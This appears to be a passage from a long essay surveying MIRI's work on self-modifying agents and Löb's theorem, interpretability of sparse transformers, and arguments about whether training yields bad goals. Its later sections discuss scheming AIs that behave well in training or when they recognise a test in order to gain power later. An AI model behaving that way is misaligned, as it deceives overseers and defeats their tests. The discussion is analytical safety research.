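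The problem also arises outside AI. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on these logics. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

None of the eight lines depends on the agent being opaque. Even if its makers had written all of its code themselves, the agent could not have approved a faster copy of itself by this rule. A readable design was therefore at best a starting point for answering MIRI's question about goal stability.

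A good objection to the model is that people trust their own future reasoning every day without proving anything about it, so an AI could too. But people do not rewrite their own brains a million times, and their everyday judgment is far less reliable than one error in a hundred million. If the AI needs only a few large changes, or if people can catch and repair a bad one, most of the case for requiring proof disappears and the obstacle matters much less.

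### Workarounds and what they cost

The most direct workaround is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms. In this scheme, T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons from T₅ can approve a successor that reasons from T₄, because T₅ includes the principle that whatever T₄ proves is true. That successor can approve one that reasons from T₃. The chain is sound, but an agent that starts a million levels up has to stop after a million changes. Each successor also accepts less mathematics than its predecessor did, even though the process is meant to produce better reasoners.

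The designers could instead forbid the successor to act. It would search for proofs and hand them to the original agent, which would check each one before doing anything. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests this, and adds that for a machine rewriting itself, it could mean limiting which parts of its code the machine may change. This avoids the obstacle because the agent never has to trust a proof it has not seen. (Yudkowsky had accepted much the same arrangement in his 2013 conversation with Amodei.) The drawback is that the part that makes decisions never improves, and everything has to pass through it.

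Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an endless chain that did not weaken, and their draft contains constructions that come close. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* calls them clever but nonstandard in flavour. Trusting successors too much causes a different failure. Suppose the goal is that somebody eventually presses a button, and each agent may leave the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's will either press the button or have a proof that someone later will. Because it trusts tomorrow's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and does nothing. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. A forum post, *a simple model of the loebstacle*, says more generally that the strongest fixes lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead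 to indefinite procrastination.

Another approach gives up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Two months later, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz circulated a draft about a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. If its probability for a statement lies strictly between two values, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact, but it never has access to the exact figure.

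That slight imprecision prevents a contradiction. Take the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the probability were below one half, the system would be certain of that, and so of the sentence, giving it a probability of 1. If the probability were above one half, the system would be certain that the sentence was false, giving it a probability of 0. The only consistent value is exactly one half, and the system cannot be certain that the value is not slightly lower. The construction shows that a reasoner can know almost everything about its own beliefs without contradicting itself. But Demski and colleagues point out that no computer could run it, and Armstrong's observation removed an obstacle without showing that any agent tiles.

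By 2015 MIRI was presenting the whole topic as *Vingean reflection*, meaning reliable reasoning about successors too clever to predict. MIRI's *New report* (2015) argues in its abstract that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not respect the Vingean principle. Such an agent chooses the action with the best average result, weighting each result by its probability, and the textbook version assumes the agent is intelligent enough to work out every result. The abstract also concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. The researchers used proof because it was the best formal model of abstract reasoning they had, and they hoped the lessons would carry over.

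Logical induction (2016) came nearest to supplying a more realistic model. Traditionally, a rational person never accepts a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose them money overall. That standard is too strict for mathematics, where a bookmaker who has spent a week computing digits of π can beat any honest person who has not. Logical induction requires only that nobody can exploit the reasoner easily, with a short program and limited computing time. Beliefs that meet this weaker standard have many good properties, including some that concern reasoning about oneself.

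Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to compute better ones, and that it lacks a suitable way of making decisions. Demski and Martín Soto added conditions to it in 2023 to get one, but Demski and his 2025 co-authors describe the result as not very good, and the work did not produce a tiling theorem.

### Tiling results since 2025

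*Understanding Trust* contains tiling theorems, which it describes as mathematical sketches. They use updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. After heads, most decision theories recommend keeping the money. Before the toss, though, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. An agent that expects to refuse therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, while a UDT agent has no such reason because it would already pay. *Seeking Collaborators*, which also calls for work on tiling, lists as a merit of the approach that it rules out most existing decision theories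 for reasons like this.

The simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. Any plan that involves self-modification can then be matched by a plan without it that produces the same outward behaviour, and so the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one enormous calculation has no later self to trust. Building a powerful agent that way is also not feasible.

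The next case is an agent that makes one decision at a time, which can leave it with a worse result than it could have had. Suppose it has to choose a button twice, with no memory in between, and earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too, and can end up with $5 instead of $10. The theorem therefore has to assume that such situations don't arise. It also assumes that any self-modification changes the response to exactly one situation and never forces a further modification, which excludes nearly everything that people mean by a self-improving AI.

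The theorem also assumes that the agent values its own future choice as highly as if it had already worked out the best option. The paper compares this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and acknowledges that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. Still, the agent in the theorem trusts itself because of how it makes decisions, without predicting what it will decide, which is what MIRI had wanted since 2013. The theorem again shows that the agent does not *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so it may do so whenever the change looks equally good. According to the paper, even improved results of this type will probably remain "woefully unrealistic".

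An unsigned and undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to relax that last assumption. Its agent may misjudge its future choices, as long as the errors shrink to zero on average as it learns. If the proofs are right, this is more realistic, but a small average error doesn't address the worry behind the programme, which was that one bad change among a million might be enough to lose the original goals. An agent that made a serious mistake at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make a thousand of them in a million steps, and its average error would still tend to zero.

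People outside MIRI's circle are also interested in proof-carrying self-modification. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin considers programs that can inspect and change themselves while they run, which have long been hard to analyze. She proposes that every such change should come with a proof, so that people can establish properties of the system even as it changes. She argues that progress in software verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. This should work best for properties that a programmer can write down exactly, which is not yet possible for a goal such as human welfare.

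### What existed when deep learning took over

When AlphaGo won in 2016, MIRI had stated the difficulty exactly and found several ways around parts of it, and logical induction followed within months. But MIRI had no general theorem showing that a capable agent could improve itself and keep its goals. Nine years later, Demski and colleagues wrote that tiling theorems were still a long way from yielding significant practical advice.

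Such a theorem also had no working system to apply to. Tiling agents act by finding proofs about the consequences of their actions, and nobody had built a useful one. The handwritten programs that worked well, like the old Stockfish, did not rewrite themselves.

The proofs also left the goal, G, unspecified. G can stand for any goal, so without a correct specification, a proof that goals stay fixed would preserve a bad goal as well as a good one. Yudkowsky and colleagues had written in 2010 that human values are extremely complicated, that people cannot see this complexity by introspection, and that an AI might have to learn these values by watching people, asking questions or scanning brains. They also argued against a fixed list of current values, since an AI programmed with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested instructions such as doing what people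 would ask for if they knew everything the AI knows, but nobody turned this into a formula that a proof could use. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical agenda, treats specifying values and Vingean reflection as separate research problems.

Hibbard's more basic objection was that an agent's proofs about the world would be no more reliable than statistical estimates. To prove anything about its environment, the agent must first assume how likely different environments are and how far to trust its own memory, and he considered these assumptions arbitrary. This counts against the tiling model, whose agents have to prove that their actions bring about G, which is a fact about the world. It does not affect the 2010 claim, which concerned the AI's motives and the code running on its chip.

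Someone sympathetic to MIRI can argue that deep learning ended a real chance of proving that an AI's goals would stay fixed. A designed AI would have had an explicit goal and a known method of reasoning, so researchers could at least have asked precisely whether its successor kept the goal. A handful of them had made progress on this question within a few years, and no theorem showed that the remaining problems were insoluble. Löb's theorem rules out one strong form of self-trust, but later work found weaker forms that it allows. On this view, the field ran out of time because neural networks became powerful before the mathematics was ready.

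A sceptic can answer that nobody had shown that proof could keep an AI's goals fixed, so there may have been no possibility to lose. The capable designed AI, the formal goal and the general theorem were all missing, and success with any one of them would not have produced the other two. The sceptic has the stronger case about what MIRI had, which was a research programme rather than a method that somebody could have used if networks had stayed weak. Whether the programme would have succeeded with another 30 years depends partly on whether anyone could have built a capable AI with an explicit goal in it at all.

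## Whether a capable AI could have been built readable

Whether opaque networks made alignment harder depends on what they are compared with. If any AI able to do what current models do would have been about as hard to read, then choosing deep learning did not mean giving up a safer alternative, though the networks might still be dangerous.

### What "scrutable" could have meant

In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asked what Yudkowsky's readable AI would have looked like. A 2022 tweet by Yudkowsky about security against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) had puzzled him. If the programmers wrote facts such as "tires are usually black" directly into the source code, the code would be enormous, because there are many kinds of tire, some are not black, and the black ones stop looking black when they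 get muddy. Byrnes thinks code of that size would be basically inscrutable, and he points to Cyc, a project that spent decades writing down common knowledge as logical statements. If the programmers instead wrote a learning algorithm that found out about tires for itself, that algorithm might be short and clear, but GPT-3 is inscrutable even though the algorithm that produced it was short and clear too.

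People who replied to Byrnes suggested two possibilities between readable facts, which look out of reach, and a readable learning algorithm, which already exists but doesn't help much. The first is a learning algorithm that stores everything it learns in a known format. Even with a billion concepts, programmers would know how a concept is stored and what the system does with it. The second is a fuller version, in which one part of the AI turns sense data into beliefs, a known algorithm updates them, another part proposes actions, and a written utility function scores the results. Programmers could then prove theorems about the parts without reading every belief.

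The other possibility was to leave the AI's model of the world unreadable and make only its values readable. A superhuman AI would know many things that people don't, so nobody could expect to follow all its beliefs, but its values might be quite simple. The idea comes from AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, which keeps its predictions about the world entirely separate from the reward it tries to maximise. One person hoped that researchers could find a similar division inside a trained network and replace the learned values with readable ones.

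Yudkowsky told Amodei something similar in 2013, when he accepted learned perception as long as readable code decided what to do. But an instruction to protect people is useful only if "people" refers to the right part of the world-model, and nobody can check that if the world-model is unreadable. This is the smiley-face problem again, because a readable goal depends on an unreadable concept. Readable values therefore require a world-model that is readable at least where the values refer to it.

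### The sprinkler model without its labels

Many people assume that AI built on logic or probability would have been readable. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that such models look readable only because people put labels on them. His example is a standard model of a wet sidewalk. The season affects how often the sprinkler runs and how often it rains, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery:

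P(season, sprinkler, rain, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

Suppose that in the model, on a summer day, the sprinkler runs with probability 0.6 and it rains with probability 0.1, independently, and that the sidewalk is wet whenever either happens. The sidewalk is then wet with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64. Seeing that it is wet raises the probability of rain from 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.64, or about 0.16. Learning that the sprinkler was on lowers the probability of rain back to 0.10, because the sprinkler already explains the water. A sensible person would reason the same way, and the model seems completely transparent.

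Without the labels, the same model is

P(A, B, C, D, E) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A) × P(D | B, C) × P(E | D)

For one value of A, observing D still raises the probability of C from 0.10 to 0.16, and observing B still brings it back to 0.10, because the calculation doesn't depend on the variables' names. But a reader can no longer tell what the variables represent. Wentworth points out that the same structure could describe sleep, with A as the season, B as room temperature, C as exercise, D as sleep quality and E as the next day's productivity.

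Wentworth thinks that interpretability means connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world, and that this is no easier for a probability model than for a neural network. A programmer can name a variable "tree", but the name doesn't guarantee that the variable reliably tracks trees. He adds that people may be lucky that deep learning is winning, since an unlabelled network has no variable names to give them the false impression that they understand it.

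He seems right about systems that learn their own variables, because nobody is going to write accurate names for a billion of them. His argument is weaker against software that people write. In the old Stockfish evaluation, somebody had written the "king safety" calculation to measure king safety, and a reader could check the name against the calculation. People have built very large models of parts of the world in this way, including game engines, Pixar's RenderMan image renderer and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. Perhaps no single person understands all of RenderMan, but its programmers can read any part they need. However, none of these programs also covers when it is rude to wear white or which inequality to try in a proof, and a general AI would have to cover both.

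Byrnes, in a reply to Wentworth's post, agrees with its main point but thinks the title goes too far. A probability model that needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a problem is easier to read than a deep learning model that needs 5,000, but if the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable and the difference hardly matters. Byrnes expects that a probability model scaled up to general intelligence would have billions of unlabelled parts.

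Even then, someone who builds a probability model knows from the start which inference algorithm it runs. If researchers discovered that a language model was running a textbook inference algorithm over a gigantic graph of unlabelled variables, they would consider it a huge breakthrough, even if they couldn't interpret the graph. Knowing the algorithm matters for safety because a system restricted to it has less room for other computations, such as making its own plans when it is supposed to be predicting. Wentworth's argument doesn't rule out this advantage, which is the one readable data structures were supposed to provide.

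### How much of the difficulty comes from the world

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the post that disputes Yudkowsky's slogan, argues that language models are unreadable because of their subject matter. An image-recognition network can build up from lines to eyes to faces, but language covers everything that exists, has existed or could not exist. Nobody has tested this explanation on a system made from logic or probability models, because no such system predicts text nearly as well as current language models.

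The post also suggests that general intelligence probably requires huge numbers of simple connected units, because neither evolution nor programmers have produced it any other way. Evolution's failure is weak evidence, since evolution could not write symbolic programs. The programmers' failure is stronger evidence. If such units are necessary, they are easier to study as matrix arithmetic than as biological neurons, because a computer does the arithmetic in fixed steps, whereas neurons fire at their own times and the timing affects what they compute.

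The subject matter determines how much a system has to store, but the arrangement can vary. A library is much easier to use than the same books in a heap. Nothing about the world requires a network to store its knowledge of tyres and its knowledge of Tudor history in the same weights. Untangling a network can make each piece clearer, but it may also leave more pieces to read. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, rewrote a transformer (the network design behind current language models) as direct connections between its features. The rewritten version had more useful connections than the original had parameters.

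One person who answered Byrnes thought that a theorem had predicted much of MIRI's failure years in advance. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next symbol. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with complexity up to n, then

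K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on p or n. A predictor that can cope with everything up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex.

The proof constructs a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor predicts after seeing the previous symbols, so a predictor that always predicts 0 gets the sequence 1111…. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor plus a few lines to flip its predictions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, and the predictor must be nearly that complex too.

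Legg also proved that, for n above some limit, nobody working in a consistent formal system can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which the first theorem rules out. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mostly experimental.

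The theorem is less of an obstacle to designing an AI from a clean theory than it seems to be. It concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, whereas an AI only has to deal with the world it is in. The sequences that cause trouble also take an extraordinarily long time to generate. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose generating program, for all large enough n, produces the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n symbols, this predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that fits those symbols to predict the next. Anyone could read this predictor, though it would be useless in practice because after 100 symbols it would need up to about 10⁶⁰ steps.

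Legg notes that a similar theorem holds if the measure of complexity includes running time. Under that measure, a predictor can count as complex because it is slow, and slow programs are not necessarily hard to understand. Long programs can also be well organised, so complexity is not the same as unreadability. Legg measures the predictor's complexity before it sees any data, so the theorem does not directly limit how clearly a learner can arrange what it learns.

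### Whether the old methods deserve regret

The same disagreement came up in a 2026 exchange on LessWrong. One writer had imagined serious alignment experts who understood what every part of the brain does and could write clean code to do the same things. A critic thought this was nostalgia for something that had never been possible. Early AI programs applied formal rules to symbols, but however good the rules were, the programs could not turn a raw picture of a kitchen into the symbols needed to fetch the milk. Later, expert systems copied specialists' decisions into large decision trees. They were useful for some tasks, but a user could follow every branch the program took and still not know why it was the right one.

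The critic compared language models to Microsoft Windows and Office. The computer scientist Alan Kay said in a talk that the two together contain about 400 million lines of code, which he considered terrible engineering. The typesetting program TeX does much of what Word does with far less code because it makes its users learn strict rules. Word lets people put nearly anything anywhere, so its programmers have to provide for every combination. On this view, a model of everything people write is in the same position as Word, and a cleverer design would not have made it small.

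Someone replied that Word is built from standard parts, such as parsers, and that most of its strange details matter only locally. A programmer who knows the general structure can change one feature without understanding the rest, but nobody can do this with an arbitrary piece of a large language model. The reply is good because it shows that the critic's own example, though huge and messy, is still readable where it needs to be. It doesn't show that people could have written a language model the same way, and the history supports the critic on that point.

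Another participant observed that if the critic was right, people may never understand a superhuman AI well enough to trust it with power. The critic expected safety to come instead from training methods that reliably produce roughly the right result. Either way, showing that a capable AI could not have been built readable would not make trained networks safer.

### Restricting how an AI is built

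Security engineering gives a better reason to want a different method. Engineers who need a secure program restrict themselves from the start to a suitable language and well-understood patterns, which can make it fairly easy to prove that the program is safe. Proving even small things about an unknown program downloaded from the internet is far harder. Trained weights are more like the downloaded program, because gradient descent keeps whatever settings lower the loss, whether or not anyone could reason about them.

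Even a very simple system can be hard to prove things about. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have failed to prove the conjecture despite enormous effort, and a similar problem could easily arise inside GPT-3's 175 billion weights. Engineers can avoid creating such problems by choosing their methods in advance, but someone who receives the finished weights has to deal with whatever is in them.

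Developers could also restrict training only partly. They could train separate pieces for jobs that people have defined and can test, then connect them according to a plan that people understand, instead of training the whole system towards a final score. This would probably let AI become more capable before something went badly wrong. It would also reduce performance, since training everything together is very effective. Developers could recover some speed by training a single network to imitate the modular system, but this would bring back some of the opacity.

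The argument shows that a restricted method would be safer if it worked, but not that one would work, and systems based on logic and rules had already fallen behind by the 1990s. One person who replied to Byrnes said that if AI built on matrices will probably kill everyone and AI built on logic probably won't, people should agree to use the method that works less well. That is reasonable, so a readable alternative doesn't need to be competitive, though it still has to be good enough to be worth using.

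### What readability costs in practice

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much capability a model loses under a fairly mild restriction. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron (a unit that computes one number, like h₁ in Cotra's small network) then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

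The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary *dense* models that predicted code equally well. This is direct evidence that a model's readability does not depend on the subject matter alone.

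One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, decides whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head, a part of the network that carries information from earlier text to later text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

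A second circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that very long lists would cause errors, and they did, both in the complete sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. Because nobody had seen this failure before, the correct prediction is much stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible diagram would be.

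Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both its ability and its readability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Llama 3.1 405B has about 10,000 times as many weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes keeping larger models readable as a challenge. OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, suggests that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. In the paper itself, however, Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way, because networks with scattered non-zero weights are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

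The circuits may also be less informative than they look. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) reproduced the main results and extended them to English tasks, such as choosing the pronoun that matches a name. He found several signs that the extracted circuits do not reflect how the full model does the task. A small circuit can do a task that the full model does another way. The successful prediction about long lists suggests that at least the bracket circuit reflects how the full model works, but Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, and they chose those three because the circuits looked simple.

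Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights without first choosing tasks. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight counted as interpretable only if its rule also worked on new text. About 15 per cent of the non-zero weights they sampled from the OpenAI model passed, as did 10 per cent from Drori's sparse model. The figure was 1.5 per cent in Drori's comparable dense model and 0.4 per cent in a small standard language model. Sparsity clearly helped, but most of the non-zero weights sampled from the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

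Restricting neuron activity instead of weights may require a smaller increase in model size. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active at a time. A language model wrote descriptions of individual neurons, then used them to predict when each neuron would be active. Its predictions were 87 per cent accurate, compared with about 60 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the loss the same. It is unknown whether this ratio holds for models trained on more than simple children's stories.

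Developers can also make an existing model sparser so that it is easier to read, but the sparser model may work differently from the original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with the attention in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. On two test tasks, only about 40 to 50 per cent of the most important attention heads were the same before and after. The sparser model is therefore a poor guide to how the original worked, though this is not a failure of the method, which was meant to reorganise the computation.

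The largest of these models, Steerling-8B, comes from a company, Guide Labs, which reports a much smaller loss in performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's design, in which a layer of labelled concepts sits between the transformer and the output. The company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to use them. The layer adds up the concepts' contributions, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score. Guide Labs says the loss in performance is small and does not grow with scale, and that the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

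If these figures hold up, a model can be made at least partly readable without ruining its performance. But the readable layer comes at the end, after an ordinary transformer determines which concepts to activate, and part of the transformer's output bypasses the labelled concepts. Wentworth's question about labels applies here too, since a concept called "honesty" is useful for safety only if it tracks honesty in situations that the training data did not cover.

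None of these experiments has found a goal in a network, which is the result that matters most to the argument about alignment. In a comment on Leo Gao's forum post about the OpenAI paper, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles that a model uses for important decisions, which he presumed involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. The experiments support MIRI's view that readability depends partly on how people build an AI, but nobody has yet built a capable AI whose goals people can read.

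## How unreadable weights are supposed to make alignment harder

The argument that unreadable weights make alignment harder has several steps. Training on examples does not fully determine the network's goal, so makers who cannot read the goal must rely on tests. A capable AI may behave differently when it recognises a test, and if it does something bad, its makers may struggle to find out why. Each step can be true without the others. Even if they all hold, the news that trained networks had become the dominant approach to AI should have changed some people's estimates of the difficulty a lot and others' very little.

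### How much the news should move an estimate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2010 thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the first very capable AI will have a readable design and a 60 per cent chance that it will be a trained network. They expect alignment to succeed 50 per cent of the time with the readable design and 10 per cent of the time with the network. Their overall chance of success is

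0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

When they learn that training won, their estimate falls from 26 to 10 per cent. A second person agrees with all of this except that they expect alignment to succeed 80 per cent of the time with a trained network. They start at

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68

and the same news raises their estimate to 80 per cent.

If r is the chance that someone gave to a readable design, and R and T are their chances of success with a readable design and with a trained network, the news changes their estimate by

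r × (T − R)

A large fall therefore requires believing both that a readable design had a real chance of coming first and that it would have been much safer. If someone was as pessimistic about networks as the first person but gave a readable design only a 5 per cent chance of coming first, their estimate would have fallen from 12 per cent to 10. MIRI was probably closer to this position than its later rhetoric suggests, since in 2013 Muehlhauser already expected the easiest route to be a jumble of machine learning. R is also a guess, because nobody finished a readable design. The steps from opacity to difficulty are reasons to think that T is low.

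### The counting argument

*Scheming AIs*, a report by AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, gives one argument for expecting training to produce a bad goal. A *schemer* is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power and pursue some other goal later. An AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now helps with all of them. More of the possible high-scoring AIs are therefore schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version of the argument: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

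Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute something fairly specific, while one that only memorises its training examples can do anything on other inputs. More of the possible networks therefore memorise, so by this reasoning training should produce a network that memorises.

They work this out for a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

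19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The network trained on only 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right, and almost all of these get nearly all other problems wrong. Yet the trained network also solved problems outside its training set.

Real networks can represent the bad assignments. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training classifiers with an extra term in the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. These classifiers were nearly perfect on the training data and close to chance on new data, and their weights were often quite near those of good networks. Ordinary gradient descent, without the extra term, reliably avoided such networks and reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data.

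Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability if nobody has a reason to favour any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, uses a nineteenth-century puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, to illustrate the problem. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is picked at random from inside the circle. Picking a chord "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure, and the same is true of picking an AI's goal at random.

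A reader replied that the choice of procedure hardly matters, because kind goals will be rare under almost any procedure unless somebody adds very specific information. The post's author countered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet a great many such animals evolved legs. The author still grants that counting provides some evidence, though less the further it is from how training works. That seems right to me, because training does add very specific information, in the form of an enormous amount of human writing, so the count of goals before training is weak evidence of what training produces.

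In a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes defends a corrected count, which counts networks. Suppose 100 bits, each a zero or a one, completely specify a network. If a function is so simple that 20 bits fix it, the other 80 can take any values, so 2⁸⁰ networks compute it. Only 2⁴⁰ networks, about a trillion times fewer, compute a function that needs 60 bits. The parody fails because it counts functions. Counting networks favours simple functions and correctly implies that a network trained on addition will usually learn to add.

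Byrnes thinks the corrected count still points towards schemers. He argues that a specification that leaves the goal blank, to be filled by whatever random values are there, is shorter than one that names helpfulness. Every goal also fits the training data if the AI is clever enough to give the right answers in order to pursue it. He concedes that this assumes an AI already capable of such planning, and that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. His argument also depends on which goals can be specified briefly inside a particular network. A network that has learned from human writing may need very few extra bits to specify "helpful".

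### Whether a bias towards simplicity answers it

Readers commenting on the announcement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a related dispute about an analogy for newcomers. In the analogy, many differently shaped AIs would pass the same test equally well, so their makers cannot know which one they will get. One critic, who shared the book's fear of superintelligence, objected that the shapes are not equally likely. Simple functions occupy broad regions of the space of possible weights, where small changes barely affect the loss, and gradient descent finds these regions easily.

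The critic also thought the book made training sound chaotic, as if a second run might produce quite different preferences. Some experiments suggest training is fairly regular. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues found that continuous paths of low loss connect the results of separate training runs. In 2022, Moschella and colleagues found that networks trained on different data can develop internal representations so similar that one network can use another's without extra training.

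A defender of the analogy replied that a regular training process is not necessarily safe. If developers don't know which data would single out concern for human welfare, the simplest function that fits their data may be one they would hate, and training may produce it every time. The critic agreed that nobody knows how to choose such data for a superintelligence, but thought this was a different problem from training that picks at random among countless possible AIs. The difference matters in practice because researchers can study a regular process on small models before anything dangerous depends on it.

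A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that gives some support to each side. An AI trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right, and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Putting the coin in random places in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this. The fix needed little data, but the researchers knew which mistake they were correcting.

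Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, show how a preference for simplicity could itself produce a bad goal. They compare two solutions that training might reach. The intended one fits the data slightly better, and the unintended one is simpler. Let d be the extra loss per example of the simple solution, c the extra complexity of the intended one, and n the number of examples. Leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is

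c × ln n − d × n

With enough data, the second term dominates and the intended solution comes out ahead, but this can take a lot of data. With invented values of c = 10 and d = 0.01, the simple solution stays ahead until about 9,100 examples. If the two solutions differ so rarely that d is only 0.0001, the simple one stays ahead until about 1.4 million. If they never differ on the training data, d is zero and more data of the same kind never helps.

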